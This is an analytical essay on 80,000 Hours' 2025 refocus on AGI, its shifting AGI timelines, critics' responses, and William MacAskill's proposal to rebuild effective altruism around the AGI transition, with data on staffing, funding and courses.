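80,000 Hours announced the change on the EA Forum in March 2025 and on its own website in April, under the title *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. It gave three reasons. It thought AGI might plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought that people could still influence the laws and norms for AI, since these were not yet in place, and that it was well placed to help more people do so.

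The newest part of the argument was the expected date of AGI. For nine years 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the top problem while still writing about many others, which was harder to justify if AGI was only five years away.

80,000 Hours set four goals for 2025. Staff would study the biggest risks from advanced AI and develop more detailed views on how to reduce them. They would explain to the public why this matters and how to help. They would connect people with useful jobs by finding more candidates for employers, approaching promising people directly and publicizing the best vacancies. They would also work faster, automate more and hire more people to make content.

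80,000 Hours said it would do "little to no" research on careers unrelated to AI and do less to build the effective altruism community. It accepted that other areas would be more neglected as a result, but it still didn't think that everyone who wants to do good should work on AI.

To decide whether a subject belonged in the new strategy, staff would ask "How much does this work help make AI go better?" rather than how closely it was related to AI. Work on pandemics can pass this test because AI may help people design biological weapons. 80,000 Hours is less excited about AI tools for health care and education, explaining in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* that companies already have commercial reasons to build them and that such tools seem less likely to prevent an existential catastrophe.

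The test is loose, since AI could affect almost any global problem, and 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it would have to make many judgement calls. It gave the example of its recent work on mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise.

### What changed for readers and applicants

Articles changed the most, because writing about other topics, such as nuclear weapons, took time away from writing about AI. 80,000 Hours told readers to expect no new articles unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. Existing ones would stay online, possibly less prominently. The web team also added a new section on AI and published an article on why AGI might arrive by 2030.

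The podcast had covered a wide range of subjects and at first kept some of that range. *EA organization updates July 2025* (2025) lists an interview with Toby Ord about AI progress and another with Hugh White about the decline of American hegemony. 80,000 Hours planned to produce far more AI episodes and later hired two more hosts.

Advisers, who already gave priority to people interested in AI risk, began accepting a smaller share of applicants and offering calls to people who could soon contribute to AI safety. The job board kept listing non-AI jobs, since they hardly interfere with finding AI jobs, but set a higher bar for them. For global health, climate change and animal welfare, 80,000 Hours said it would rely more on outside evaluators and might overlook less established employers.

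80,000 Hours was already growing quickly before the change:

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 14.7 | 24.1 | 36.8 |
| Spending | $3.2 million | $6.7 million | $10.4 million |
| Website visits | 3.5 million | 4.6 million | 6.6 million |
| Podcast hours heard or watched | 129,000 | 275,000 | 375,000 |
| Vacancies published on the job board | 1,820 | 4,317 | 5,498 |
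| Applications for advising | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |

In 2020 advisers held about one call for every three applications. By 2024, before the new strategy, they held one for every seven. The higher bar then cut the number of calls by about 20%, according to the same review. In early 2026 the advisers aimed for roughly 300 calls a quarter, or 1,200 a year, slightly fewer than in 2024.

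Most of the growth in 2025 came from video. In July 80,000 Hours launched a YouTube channel called AI in Context. Its first long film, about a scenario of very rapid AI progress called AI 2027, had 5.1 million views by the September review. By then, people had spent more than twice as many hours with 80,000 Hours' content as in all of 2024. But watching a 34-minute film takes much less commitment than changing careers, and 80,000 Hours suspected that its podcast's YouTube audience was less engaged than its listeners elsewhere.

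Website visits, by contrast, fell in 2025. In its *Half-year update* for the end of that year, 80,000 Hours attributed the fall mainly to doing less marketing to attract newsletter subscribers. It had found that its paid advertising did not attract promising users cheaply enough. The fall is therefore poor evidence that the focus on AI drove readers away.

Figures from the job board and headhunting service come closer to measuring effects on people's careers. For the same update, 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 employers and learned of about 181 new placements through the job board. Applicants from the board made up around a fifth of the top candidates at the 45 employers that gave usable answers, though the number of weaker applicants had also grown. The headhunting service, restarted in 2023, had carried out 491 searches by mid-2025, and 80,000 Hours knew of 24 placements in which those searches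 had made some difference.

As part of the push for automation, 80,000 Hours' headhunting team introduced an AI system in April 2025 that cut the human work on a search from 2–5 hours to as little as 5 minutes. By the end of the year, 80,000 Hours was putting more effort into searches that people run with help from AI, because it thought a few excellent lists for top organisations were worth more than many good ones.

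80,000 Hours had 50 staff by early 2026. In May, Arden Koehler advertised eight more positions in *80 000 hours is hiring a lot right now come join us* and called staff capacity one of the organisation's biggest bottlenecks. User numbers for 2026 are harder to find. 80,000 Hours now publishes short updates every six months, and the latest one on its *Organisational reviews* page in September 2026 covered the end of 2025.

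### How far it went beyond alignment

80,000 Hours widened its focus most clearly in its June 2025 ranking of problems. Until then, its main article on AI risk had mostly been about AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests, according to *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025). The new ranking placed AI-enabled power grabs near the top as a separate problem. 80,000 Hours thought they might be even more important to consider than AI takeover because so few people worked on them. It also gave more space to newer concerns, including the moral status of digital minds and "gradual disempowerment", in which competition pushes people to hand over control to AI a little at a time.

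The same update removed building effective altruism, global priorities research and better institutional decision-making, three older subjects, from the list. 80,000 Hours said it still valued them but found it confusing to rank ways of solving problems alongside the problems. The update also moved nuclear weapons into the entry on conflict between great powers.

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's paper on coups, wrote the new entry, now called *Extreme power concentration*. Hadshar first published it in April 2025 and updated it that December. It covers coups and two slower ways a few people might gain control. The first is economic. Governments have a financial reason to keep their citizens healthy and productive, because citizens do the work and pay taxes. That reason would disappear if AI companies provided nearly all of a government's income, even if elections continued. The second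 is that people might lose the ability to understand what is happening and act together, especially if they get their news and advice from AI systems controlled by the same few people.

80,000 Hours gives power concentration its highest rating, but advises most readers to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, because the field is so new and a badly executed plan could backfire. It knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem, and fewer working on it full time.

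80,000 Hours is more cautious in its support for AI tools that improve collective decisions. Some would help people work out what is true, for example by checking facts or forecasting a policy's effects. Others would help rivals cooperate, for example by finding a deal both would accept or checking that each side keeps its promises. In an article that draws heavily on Forethought's work, 80,000 Hours argues that even a few months' gain could matter if it lets countries verify a safety agreement before someone builds a dangerous system.

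80,000 Hours partly agrees with the objection that companies will build such tools anyway, and suggests looking for gaps in the market. Traders will pay for better financial forecasts, for example, but there is much less money in helping people reason about ethics. 80,000 Hours would like to see a few hundred more people in the field and rates the field "sometimes recommended", one step below its top problems. It notes that the Forethought researchers whose work it used are more optimistic about having many more people involved.

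80,000 Hours took up AI consciousness before it adopted its new strategy. In September 2024, Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours argued that work on it could be competitive with work on the top problems, in *Is understanding the moral status of digital minds a pressing world problem?* He did not rank it among them because it lacked a developed field. 80,000 Hours kept it as an emerging priority in 2025. That August, Wiblin and Rodriguez's *80,000 Hours Podcast* featured Kyle Fish, the first AI welfare researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Fish had found that two AI systems left to talk freely soon started discussing their own consciousness.

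80,000 Hours made an exception to its narrower focus for Benjamin Todd's 2026 book, a new edition of its career guide, because the text was nearly ready and Penguin Random House had agreed to publish it. It expected the book to reach more people and encourage them to think about the good their careers could do. The new edition adds two chapters on AI, which argue, among other things, that AI is the most pressing issue facing society.

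*A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, which Todd adapted from the book, still makes a full case for other causes. He reports, for example, that a ten-year campaign kept around a billion hens out of cramped cages for about $85 million, or less than nine cents per hen. On AI, Todd discusses weapons and the danger of war between states that fear being left behind, but he calls losing control of AI "perhaps the greatest risk of all". He spends the most time on that risk because he considers it the least understood.

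In its overall strategy, published in May, 80,000 Hours (2026) gives three examples of the problems it focuses on: misaligned AI that seeks power, extreme concentration of power, and biological risks that AI makes worse. It considers such problems the most pressing in the world "by a considerable margin". Power concentration is therefore now central to its work. The organisation also has articles on digital minds and decision-making tools and includes them on its list of problems, but gives them lower priority.

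80,000 Hours also narrowed its focus, though this is only partly visible on its website. In November 2026, the site's menu still listed factory farming, global health and climate change as core problems. But in a note accompanying its problem list, the organization says it no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI, so its views on them are likely to become out of date.

### From "AGI by 2030" to "within the next decade"

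When 80,000 Hours first posted the strategy on the forum, it called AGI by 2030 "plausible". According to a footnote in the website version, it kept this wording through January 2026, then changed it to AGI "within the next decade". The list of problems changed in the same way. Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced the list in January 2026 with the words "as soon as 2030", and by March the official list also referred to the next decade.

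In the footnote, 80,000 Hours says it still considers AGI by 2030 plausible but now thinks arrival between 2030 and 2035 is more likely. It gives neither period a probability above 50%, which leaves open whether it considers AGI by 2035 likely overall. For example, a forecast of 25% for AGI by 2030, 35% for the following five years and 40% for later or never would put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 60%, while a forecast of 10%, 20% and 70% would put it at 30%.

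The revision followed a wider shift in forecasts of when AGI would arrive. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, made predictions of early arrival popular early that year. In the second half, forecasts moved even later than they had been before those models appeared.

Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, said that another big shift in mood was already under way when he released the earlier episode, and that evidence of faster progress had accumulated since. He cited the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 but called them "alien tools" two months later. 80,000 Hours seems to have softened its wording just as the evidence began to suggest faster progress.

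In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours used a third date, saying that AI able to do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks would probably exist by 2040 and might come much sooner. It said it had chosen a conservative date to avoid frequent changes to the document, and asked readers not to treat it as its current forecast. In his adapted chapter, Todd gives AI a "fair chance" of being able to take on open-ended projects, such as running a sales campaign, by 2035. These statements are compatible because "plausible", "fair chance" and "likely" express different degrees of confidence.

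A delay of a few years only slightly weakens the case for focusing on AI, since 80,000 Hours had ranked it first long before anyone there expected AGI by 2030. The delay matters more to individual readers, because a student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 would finish too late to influence AGI that arrives in 2029, but would have some time to help if it arrives in 2034.

### The critics and the replies

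Several critics wanted a separate brand for the new work. On the forum, a commenter named Rocky found the new direction valuable but wanted 80,000 Hours to launch it under another name and keep at least a small version of the old service under the existing one. The site had been refined over 13 years, ranked high in search results and had the community's trust, and Rocky thought newer projects could not replace these advantages quickly. Rocky also argued that if transformative AI were only five years away, the world would need experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not those experts believed the forecast.

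80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate website and might still create one. Its main decision, however, was how to use its existing staff and site, and the site did not convey how urgent it believed AI to be. It agreed that nuclear and biological risks remained important and said that work on them could pass its test. Staff also commented that a new site would take time to build when the change seemed urgent, and that an organisation willing to follow the evidence to any cause should tell its audience which cause it thinks comes first.

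That last point is convincing and resembles Zabel's worry about being honest with newcomers. The argument about time is weaker. AI in Context, a new brand, had more than 150,000 subscribers within about two months, over three times as many as the main 80,000 Hours channel. The comparison is imperfect because a career service needs more trust than a video channel, but 80,000 Hours did find a large new audience quickly without using its old name. The later revision of its forecast also gave it somewhat more time to try.

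Other critics worried that an adviser that leads with AI might lose newcomers, many of whom first come to effective altruism through global health or animal welfare and only later take an interest in AI. One staff member said the effect was uncertain because AI no longer seems abstract to most people. Another said the change was a definite loss for bringing people into the movement, but thought it was worth it.

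In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, BiologyTranslated (2025), a young community organiser, described moving from clinical medicine towards preventing pandemics after finding the site's long list of problems. BiologyTranslated thought there was a more than 50% chance that they would never have joined the movement if the site had covered only AI at the time. This is one person's guess and can't show how many others would say the same. But the site was the most commonly mentioned influence in the survey, so even a modest drop in its appeal to people who care about other causes could noticeably change who joins.

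BiologyTranslated accepted that the focus on AI might be justified but complained mainly that 80,000 Hours had apparently neither warned nor consulted the community. Local groups used 80,000 Hours articles in their introductory courses and were now unsure whether the links would keep working. BiologyTranslated also saw the announcement as part of a series of sudden changes, including one at the course provider BlueDot Impact.

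One commenter replied that the announcement was only "a codification of what has been long true", because the most influential people in effective altruism had always focused on AI. The commenter preferred openness about this, which would help young people make informed decisions. Another commenter disagreed with the new strategy but doubted that consultation would have achieved much, and thought an independent organisation should do what it believes is best.

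BiologyTranslated moved slightly towards these views but kept the practical point that a few months' notice would have given other advisers time to prepare. This is the strongest part of the complaint, because 80,000 Hours could have given notice without putting its decision to a vote, and it hoped other organisations would fill the gaps. In its announcement, it even suggested that someone start a career service for nuclear security or biosecurity.

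Critics also worried about the organisation's reputation. If AI stalled at an impressive but ordinary level, 80,000 Hours might lose credibility for years. A staff member accepted this but said that a stall would probably be better for the world, and that 80,000 Hours should not hide its beliefs to protect its name. A commenter added that people rarely mention the opposite possibility, that 80,000 Hours gets credit for recognising the most important problem early. On Wiblin's account of 2026, a stall looks less likely than it did when the critics raised it. The footnote about 2030 would also make a stall less embarrassing, because it openly records that 80,000 Hours changed its mind.

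One suggestion was for 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to conditions for returning to its broader work, such as investment in AI falling below a certain sum or models failing a chosen test by 2030. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours had already said it would look for signs that the strategy was going wrong, but would have a "reasonably high threshold" for changing the overall approach. In its 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours describes itself as cause-neutral and says its work would change if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem, but it gives no figure or date that would prompt a change.

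A fixed trigger for turning back would have drawbacks, since investment could fall for reasons unrelated to AI's capabilities, and a benchmark chosen in 2025 might soon become irrelevant. But without any stated condition, outsiders can't easily tell whether persisting is patient or stubborn. The change of forecast in early 2026 did not settle that question, because a delay of a few years would hardly have met a sensible condition for turning back.

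### Who advises everyone else

80,000 Hours now refers people with other interests to other organizations. In its announcement, it named Probably Good, which supports people working on a wider range of problems, and Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people pursue careers helping animals. High Impact Professionals works with people who have established careers. Someone who wants to work on nuclear security for reasons unrelated to AI has fewer obvious options.

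More money became available for career advice in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has run a fund for effective giving and careers since 2022. The fund made more than 60 grants worth over $30 million in its first few years and had nearly three times as much to spend in 2026 as in earlier years. It planned two to four public calls for applications and had already opened one for organisations that help people into careers that do a lot of good. Its ideas for projects included coaching for senior professionals, partnerships with university careers offices and services that match candidates with employers.

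The increase is smaller than it first appears because the fund's past grants come to perhaps $8 million a year, less than 80,000 Hours alone spent in 2024. Career advice received only part of that sum, which also paid for organisations that raise donations for global health, the launch of new charities, and research. The tripling may not last, since some of the extra money for 2026 was left over from earlier years.

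It was also not clearly a response to what 80,000 Hours had done. Coefficient Giving said its grantees had done well and that it now took a broader view of their benefits, such as influencing major funders and training people for important jobs. The careers grantees it highlighted from 2025 mostly served people heading for government or research. They included Effective Thesis, which helps students choose useful research topics, and a network for policy students at top American universities. It did not highlight Probably Good, Animal Advocacy Careers or High Impact Professionals.

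Coefficient Giving hopes that within three to five years the organisations it funds will help more than 1,000 people a year change careers. But it wonders whether it is drawn too much towards fundraising, where results come quickly and are easy to count, and away from career work, whose effects take years to appear.

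## The proposal to rebuild effective altruism around the AGI transition

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) proposed changing what the whole effective altruism movement taught, discussed and worked on, similar to the change 80,000 Hours had made to its own advice. He first wrote the essay as a memo for the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who lead EA organisations, then posted it on the EA Forum in October 2025.

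### The third way

By then AI safety had become a field with its own institutions, and MacAskill kept hearing two reactions. Some people thought EA had done its job by noticing AI about ten years before everyone else, and could now fade away. He heard this at Constellation, an office for people working on AI safety. Others wanted EA to return to global health, animal welfare and encouraging people to donate.

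MacAskill wanted a third way, in which EA would make the transition to a post-AGI society one of its main concerns while continuing its older work. He compared this to the Enlightenment, whose thinkers helped design the institutions of the modern era, and suggested that EA could help do the same for the age of AGI.

The movement's existing causes were mainly global health, factory farming, AI safety, biological risks and "meta" work, such as building the movement itself. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* keeps all five and adds eleven:

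- the character of AI systems, their welfare, and their economic and political rights
- persuasion by AI, and AI tools for better reasoning and coordination
- coups carried out with AI, the preservation of democracy, and gradual disempowerment
- the governance of space
- s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale
- macrostrategy, the study of which big decisions matter most for the long-term future

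Most of these come from Forethought's research. MacAskill called the list illustrative and did not rank it. The list is somewhat less broad than it looks, because coups, democracy and gradual disempowerment are closely related.

He included rough targets in the proposal. At least 30% of what EA courses teach should concern causes outside AI safety, biological risks, animal welfare and global health. Perhaps half of the movement's online debate should be about the transition to AGI. About 15% of people should work mainly on the new causes, rising to 30% or more over time. At least half should consider moving into them within a few years.

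The target for the number of people starts low because the new areas still have few organisations to hire newcomers and few fellowships to train them. MacAskill expected a period in which many people discussed these problems, a few built the organisations or did the early research, and most worked on something else until the field was ready. The situation reminded him of work on AI takeover or biological risks around 2014.

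### Why EA, and why these causes

MacAskill's main reason was that the new causes were neglected. He thought that together they were at least as important as alignment and biological risks, but that almost no trained people were available to work on them. AI safety had several training programmes, and some employers offered new technical researchers around $1 million a year, including shares. Someone who ran public campaigns would earn far less and receive more abuse. He concluded that one more person in the new areas would generally do more good than one more in technical safety or safety governance.

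High salaries are ambiguous evidence for this. They give people a reason to go into safety research without encouragement from EA, but they also show that employers still want more researchers than they can find. One commenter thought the new causes were as important as MacAskill said but much harder to work on, because they offered little feedback or mentoring. The commenter worried that a newcomer could easily achieve nothing or push a young field in a bad direction, and suspected that effective altruists overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it. The commenter suggested keeping the new areas in mind for a move in three or four years. MacAskill expected most people to do something close to this.

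His next reason was that EA seemed "intellectually adrift". He found the EA Forum underwhelming and thought many of the best discussions had moved to private documents and chat channels. This decline could reinforce itself, since people with good ideas do not want to post where nobody interesting replies. But it could also reverse, as it had at LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI that recovered after a relaunch. The new causes raised many unanswered questions, which might draw people back.

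An academic replied that serious EA writing had partly moved to magazines such as Asterisk and Works in Progress, where it gets editors and more readers. Nick Laing objected that a movement should be judged by what it achieves. He pointed to progress against factory farming and to the $310 million that the charity evaluator GiveWell had raised in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. He argued that ideas come in bursts, and that thousands of people need to keep doing the work they have learned to do in between.

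MacAskill said he had not meant to assess the whole movement. But he expected more change in the next two decades than in the last couple of centuries, and thought it would be very surprising if the old priorities were still right by then. He gave examples of movements that had become stuck, including environmentalists who opposed nuclear power. His reply answers the claim that EA can manage without new ideas, but not Laing's warning about moving experienced people too quickly. A livelier forum is a weak reason to change causes, and MacAskill called it a "fortunate bonus".

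His last reason concerned the kind of people EA attracts. Koehler (2025), who runs the 80,000 Hours website but was writing in a personal capacity, had made this argument more fully two weeks earlier in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*. Koehler argued that people trying to make AGI go well have to keep questioning their plans, because nobody reliably knows how to do it. Koehler also argued that AGI will raise moral questions that common sense has never had to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have, and that because AI offers so much money and power, people need a community that rewards them for doing the right thing rather than pursuing either.

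Koehler thought EA was the best existing candidate. The rationalists, the community around LessWrong, care more about thinking well than doing good. The professional AI safety field spends less time re-examining its moral aims than EA does. The School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to take up morally important careers, did not seem to work on AI. A new movement might fit better, but it would take time to build and would probably fail.

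One commenter replied that EA's work on AI safety had become "a talent program for Anthropic", which is a serious charge if EA's main advantage is that it helps people resist money and status. Another had the opposite impression: in their experience, effective altruists made up less than a quarter of the trust and safety teams at leading AI companies, but more than 80% of the least glamorous safety projects. Both could be right, because if the companies employ far more people than those projects do, they could still hire most of the effective altruists who enter the field.

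MacAskill's own evidence was Caleb Parikh's list of well-known safety researchers who had posted on the EA Forum, along with examples too sensitive to publish. The list shows that EA, or circles close to it, produced many prominent people in AI safety, but not that EA's way of thinking made them good at their jobs or that the movement can still attract such people.

A researcher on gradual disempowerment saw a drawback to recruiting from EA, because effective altruists tend to judge actions by their consequences for individuals, which may be a poor way to understand how AI will change cultures or institutions. The researcher would not choose to double the number of people in these fields if all the newcomers thought that way. MacAskill answered that many groups should work on the problems but almost nobody did, and that work on alignment had once depended on a similarly narrow group.

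Claire Zabel's 2022 memo had urged recruiters to talk less about EA and more about the risk itself. In her response, she agreed with MacAskill that this shift had gone too far. She added that most of EA's former intellectual leaders still held its values and worked towards its goals, but no longer expected to achieve much through EA as a movement.

### Growing the movement or using it better

MacAskill also thought leaders should put more effort into improving EA's culture, even at some cost to its growth. In a footnote he borrowed a simple model from economics:

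V = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

V is the good the movement does, K is its money and L is its labour. A covers everything that determines how well the movement uses its money and labour, including its culture, institutions and knowledge. The exponent α measures how much results depend on money. MacAskill thought α was below 0.5 for work on the long-term future, because that work needs people more than money.

If α were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the money would increase the good done by about 23% (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). Doubling the people would increase it by 62%, and doubling A would increase it by 100%.

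He thought even this was too generous to money, because it is hard to hire people who share EA's aims. He also expected returns to fall as the movement grew, since it takes the best opportunities first. The next table shows how each change affects the result, again with invented values. The middle column uses V = A ÷ (0.3/K + 0.7/L), starting from one unit each of money and labour. The last column also raises the contribution of money and labour to the power of 0.8.

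| Gain in good done from doubling… | Simple model | Money replaces people less easily | Returns also fall with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 23% | 18% | 14% |
| People | 62% | 54% | 41% |
| Money and people | 100% | 100% | 74% |
| The quality of their use | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row is 100% by definition, so it can't show that improving the culture is the better investment. Showing that would require knowing what it would take to double A, which the model doesn't include. MacAskill believed that there were easy improvements to make and that getting the focus slightly wrong could make people ten times less effective, but neither belief comes from the model.

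The model is more useful for thinking about a large increase in funding. MacAskill expected hundreds of people with stakes in AI companies to have billions of dollars in total to give away. In the simple version, ten times as much money with the same people would only double the good done, but any improvement in A would then be worth twice as much as before. The balance could change again once AI can do the work, because money would then buy as much labour as an organisation needs.

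The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences and supports its local groups, had chosen growth. Zach Robinson and Oscar Howie (2026) reported in *Building sustainable momentum* that the number of people engaging with CEA's programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025 at every level of involvement, while its comparable spending rose by only 0.4%. That suggests growth required little extra money, which weakens the case for moving effort away from it. But the figures only measure participation, so they don't show whether the movement was making better use of its members.

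### Student groups and courses

MacAskill understood that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups at universities, and thought this was probably a mistake, at least to the extent it was happening. He assumed that a typical student member was 20 in 2025 and that almost everyone would need three years to start contributing to AI safety, so the typical member would start in 2028 at the earliest. That student would have a few years to do useful work before AI made it too late on his median forecast, but almost none if AGI arrived sooner, when extra safety researchers would be needed most.

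Many of the new causes would matter whether or not people solved alignment, and they would matter more if AI arrived slowly. The causes also suit students, who have time to think about strange ideas. MacAskill admitted the argument was not yet decisive, but expected it to get stronger each year.

For students, the proposal works better for some causes than others. Questions about AI rights or space may stay open for decades, so a student who is ready in 2030 could still help. But Forethought itself expects AI to help people seize power before it could take over alone, so students who want to prevent coups face much the same deadline as alignment researchers and have fewer places to learn.

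The best counterargument MacAskill had heard, and one he thought was strong, was that interest in AI safety was booming and a university with only an EA group would miss out. He therefore advised having both EA and AI safety groups where possible, holding joint events on AGI preparedness, and having AI safety groups cover more of the new causes.

One former student thought AI safety groups had been doing better than EA groups because, at their university, the AI safety group attracted people who wanted to act on ideas, while the EA group attracted people who wanted to talk about them. The student hoped that AGI preparedness could revive EA groups but worried that it might become another interesting pastime. By early 2026, CEA had restarted several university EA groups, including Stanford's, and in March Reardon announced a project to rebuild in-person EA communities.

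At least one large AI safety group still taught mostly the older subjects in 2026. MAIA, the AI alignment group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, devoted most of its summer syllabus for *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) to AI forecasting, misalignment, technical safety and policy.

BlueDot Impact, which offers free online courses, had gone further before MacAskill wrote his essay. Its *AGI Strategy* course takes 25 hours, spread over five days or five weeks. Each day or week, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then two hours discussing the material in a group of about eight. BlueDot has trained about 12,000 people across its courses and says most people start with this one.

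BlueDot Impact's syllabus offers four threats to study: power concentration, gradual disempowerment, catastrophic pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. On power concentration, *Unit 3* assigns Forethought's paper on coups. MacAskill was pleased to see it there but thought the course could go much further. The sections on power concentration and gradual disempowerment take two hours and 15 minutes, or 9% of the course. MacAskill's 30% target was for EA's own courses, but it gives a rough idea of how much further this one could go.

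For those courses, one commenter proposed two introductions to EA, one of them centred on AI, because a single course would annoy some people however much AI it covered. Each version could include a little of the other's material.

### If AI takeover is very likely

MacAskill accepted that his first two reasons might look weak to someone who thought AI would probably take over, because preventing takeover would seem to be all that mattered. Toby Ord replied that this does not follow, even if takeover is likely. If there is a 90% chance of takeover and, should humanity avoid it, a 90% chance of wasting most of the future's value, the chance of a nearly ideal future is 1%. Eliminating either risk would raise that to 10%, but halving both would raise it to about 30%.

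MacAskill had in mind a less symmetrical case, with a 90% chance of takeover and other problems that would destroy half of the remaining value. That leaves 5% of what the future could be worth. Eliminating the risk of takeover would raise this to 50%, and halving both problems would raise it to 41%. He thought halving both was probably easier.

These examples involve enormous changes, but a single donor or student can make only a tiny one. With MacAskill's numbers, reducing the risk of takeover by a tenth, from 90% to 81%, would add 4.5 percentage points to the value of the future. Reducing the other losses by a tenth, from 50% to 45%, would add half a point. The same proportional reduction is therefore worth nine times as much for takeover as for the other losses, and the wider agenda is the better choice only if progress on it is more than nine times as easy. That could be true of problems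 that only a handful of people study, but it would have to be shown for each problem separately.

A commenter who works at Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, rejected the idea that these are separate problems. The commenter argued that superintelligence will take control from humans whether or not it is friendly, so almost everything depends on whether it is friendly, and saw little chance of a future that loses between a tenth and nine-tenths of its value. Preserving democracy would then matter mainly as a way to get friendly AI. Another commenter thought that work on democracy, persuasion and coups was more useful than extra alignment work even for getting friendly AI, because it would help people get through the intelligence explosion.

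EA Forum users had already debated the underlying choice in March 2025, during *Existential Choices Debate Week*. They marked on a scale how far they agreed that, on the margin, reducing the chance of our extinction is better than improving the futures in which we survive. *Discussion Thread* defines the margin as the next talented person or funder who has no preference between the two.

The word "our" was a problem because the organisers defined it as all intelligent life that originates on Earth. If AI killed every human and built its own civilisation, that would count as survival. MacAskill pointed out during the week that most alignment work therefore counted as making futures better rather than ensuring survival, the opposite of what many readers would assume. He suggested dividing the choice into four kinds of work.

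*Best of*, the Forum's weekly round-up, displayed the final vote, but the vote is a poor guide to what people wanted to fund. One participant thought AI risk deserved the most attention but voted against the statement because of the definition. Another ignored the definition and agreed fairly strongly. Two people who both put AI takeover first could therefore have voted differently.

The voters' reasons are more informative. Several favoured preventing extinction because they doubted that anyone could reliably improve the distant future. One noted that people a century ago would have chosen futures that look bad today, while most moral views support avoiding extinction. On the other side, some argued that very few people were thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future, and others that a future full of suffering would not be worth saving. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill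 and other special guests*, the organiser, Toby Tremlett (2025), suggested asking whether any way of improving the future is as widely supported across moral views as preventing extinction. That remains a hard question for MacAskill's agenda, though preventing a dictatorship would probably come closer than planning an ideal society.

One participant thought the debate should not have happened at all. They argued that few projects clearly help either to prevent extinction or to improve the future without doing both, and that discussing whether to trade one against the other makes effective altruists look out of touch. The objection is fair for much AI governance work, which can help with both. It is less convincing for work on AI welfare or space, where the choice affects who gets money.

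### If there is too little time

Someone who expects AGI within about three years might also doubt that the new causes have time to produce results. MacAskill agreed that they would achieve less then, but still something. He also questioned the common view that people should focus on scenarios where AGI comes early because their work would make the most difference in them. If AGI comes later, a movement has time to grow and people can make better-informed decisions. An early transition will probably be more chaotic, so even a world that avoids catastrophe may turn out worse.

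That last point can also support the new causes, since a more chaotic world would benefit more from people prepared for problems other than takeover. But preparation needs trained people, and MacAskill had already admitted that the new fields lacked them. The faster AI progress that 80,000 Hours described in 2026 makes this objection harder to dismiss than when he wrote. It also makes another commenter's estimate of a less than 0.1% chance of AGI within seven years look much too low. MacAskill had allowed for a long delay and planned to reassess his own focus after five years.

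Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, thought some of the new problems could not be solved in time without pausing AI for decades. For example, protecting the welfare of AI systems might require understanding consciousness, and AGI might favour concentrated power whatever anyone does. Dai worried that a movement built to solve these problems would fill up with people whose careers depended on having solutions, which would make it harder for them to admit that a pause was necessary.

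MacAskill supported slowing the intelligence explosion and pausing when AI reached human level. But he thought each extra period would help less than the one before, so going from six months to a year would be worth at least as much as going from ten years to twenty. The shorter delay is also much easier to achieve.

Dai replied with an example in which the chance of solving one problem after a pause of x years is 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10). That chance starts at 50%, then rises to 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. If a good future requires solving four such problems, the chance of solving all four rises from 6% to 32% to 59%, and the second decade adds slightly more than the first.

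Under the formula, long pauses can be worth more than MacAskill assumed, but only if failing at one problem ruins almost everything. If society can mishandle space and still treat digital minds well, partial progress counts and shorter delays look better. Dai said his worry about overconfidence did not depend on the formula. MacAskill did not really answer that worry, but he listed things to do without a pause, such as training AI systems to work on these problems sooner and making sure leaders listen to the results. Dai doubted that people could tell good answers from merely persuasive ones.

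### What "principles-first" should mean

CEA had already decided against becoming an AI organisation. In *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* (August 2024), its new chief executive, Zach Robinson, committed it to promoting EA's methods and values rather than a fixed list of causes. He thought that there should also be organisations that build particular fields, but that CEA was among those best suited to the more general work.

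Robinson offered his own career as an example. A friend tried for years to interest him in AI safety, without success. Robinson then joined Open Philanthropy because he wanted to help others effectively, and came to take AI seriously after long conversations with people who shared his values. He also cited a 2019 survey in which 42% of effective altruists said they had changed their main cause since joining. The survey is better evidence than the anecdote that a movement with several causes helps people change their minds, but it doesn't show whether they changed for good reasons.

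MacAskill supported the principles-first approach but worried that people used it as an excuse to keep the same causes. He argued that if the world has changed dramatically, people who follow principles should expect their priorities to change too. A commenter asked for a prominent example of someone using the approach this way. MacAskill had mentioned only private conversations and the tone of online discussion.

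CEA's figures partly support his complaint. A third of the main-stage content at its main conferences in 2023 covered subjects common to all causes. Of the rest, 64% was about existential risk, 21% about global health and 15% about animal welfare. CEA was clearly not using its principles to avoid AI, and Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention. But these traditional categories don't distinguish a talk on coups from one on alignment.

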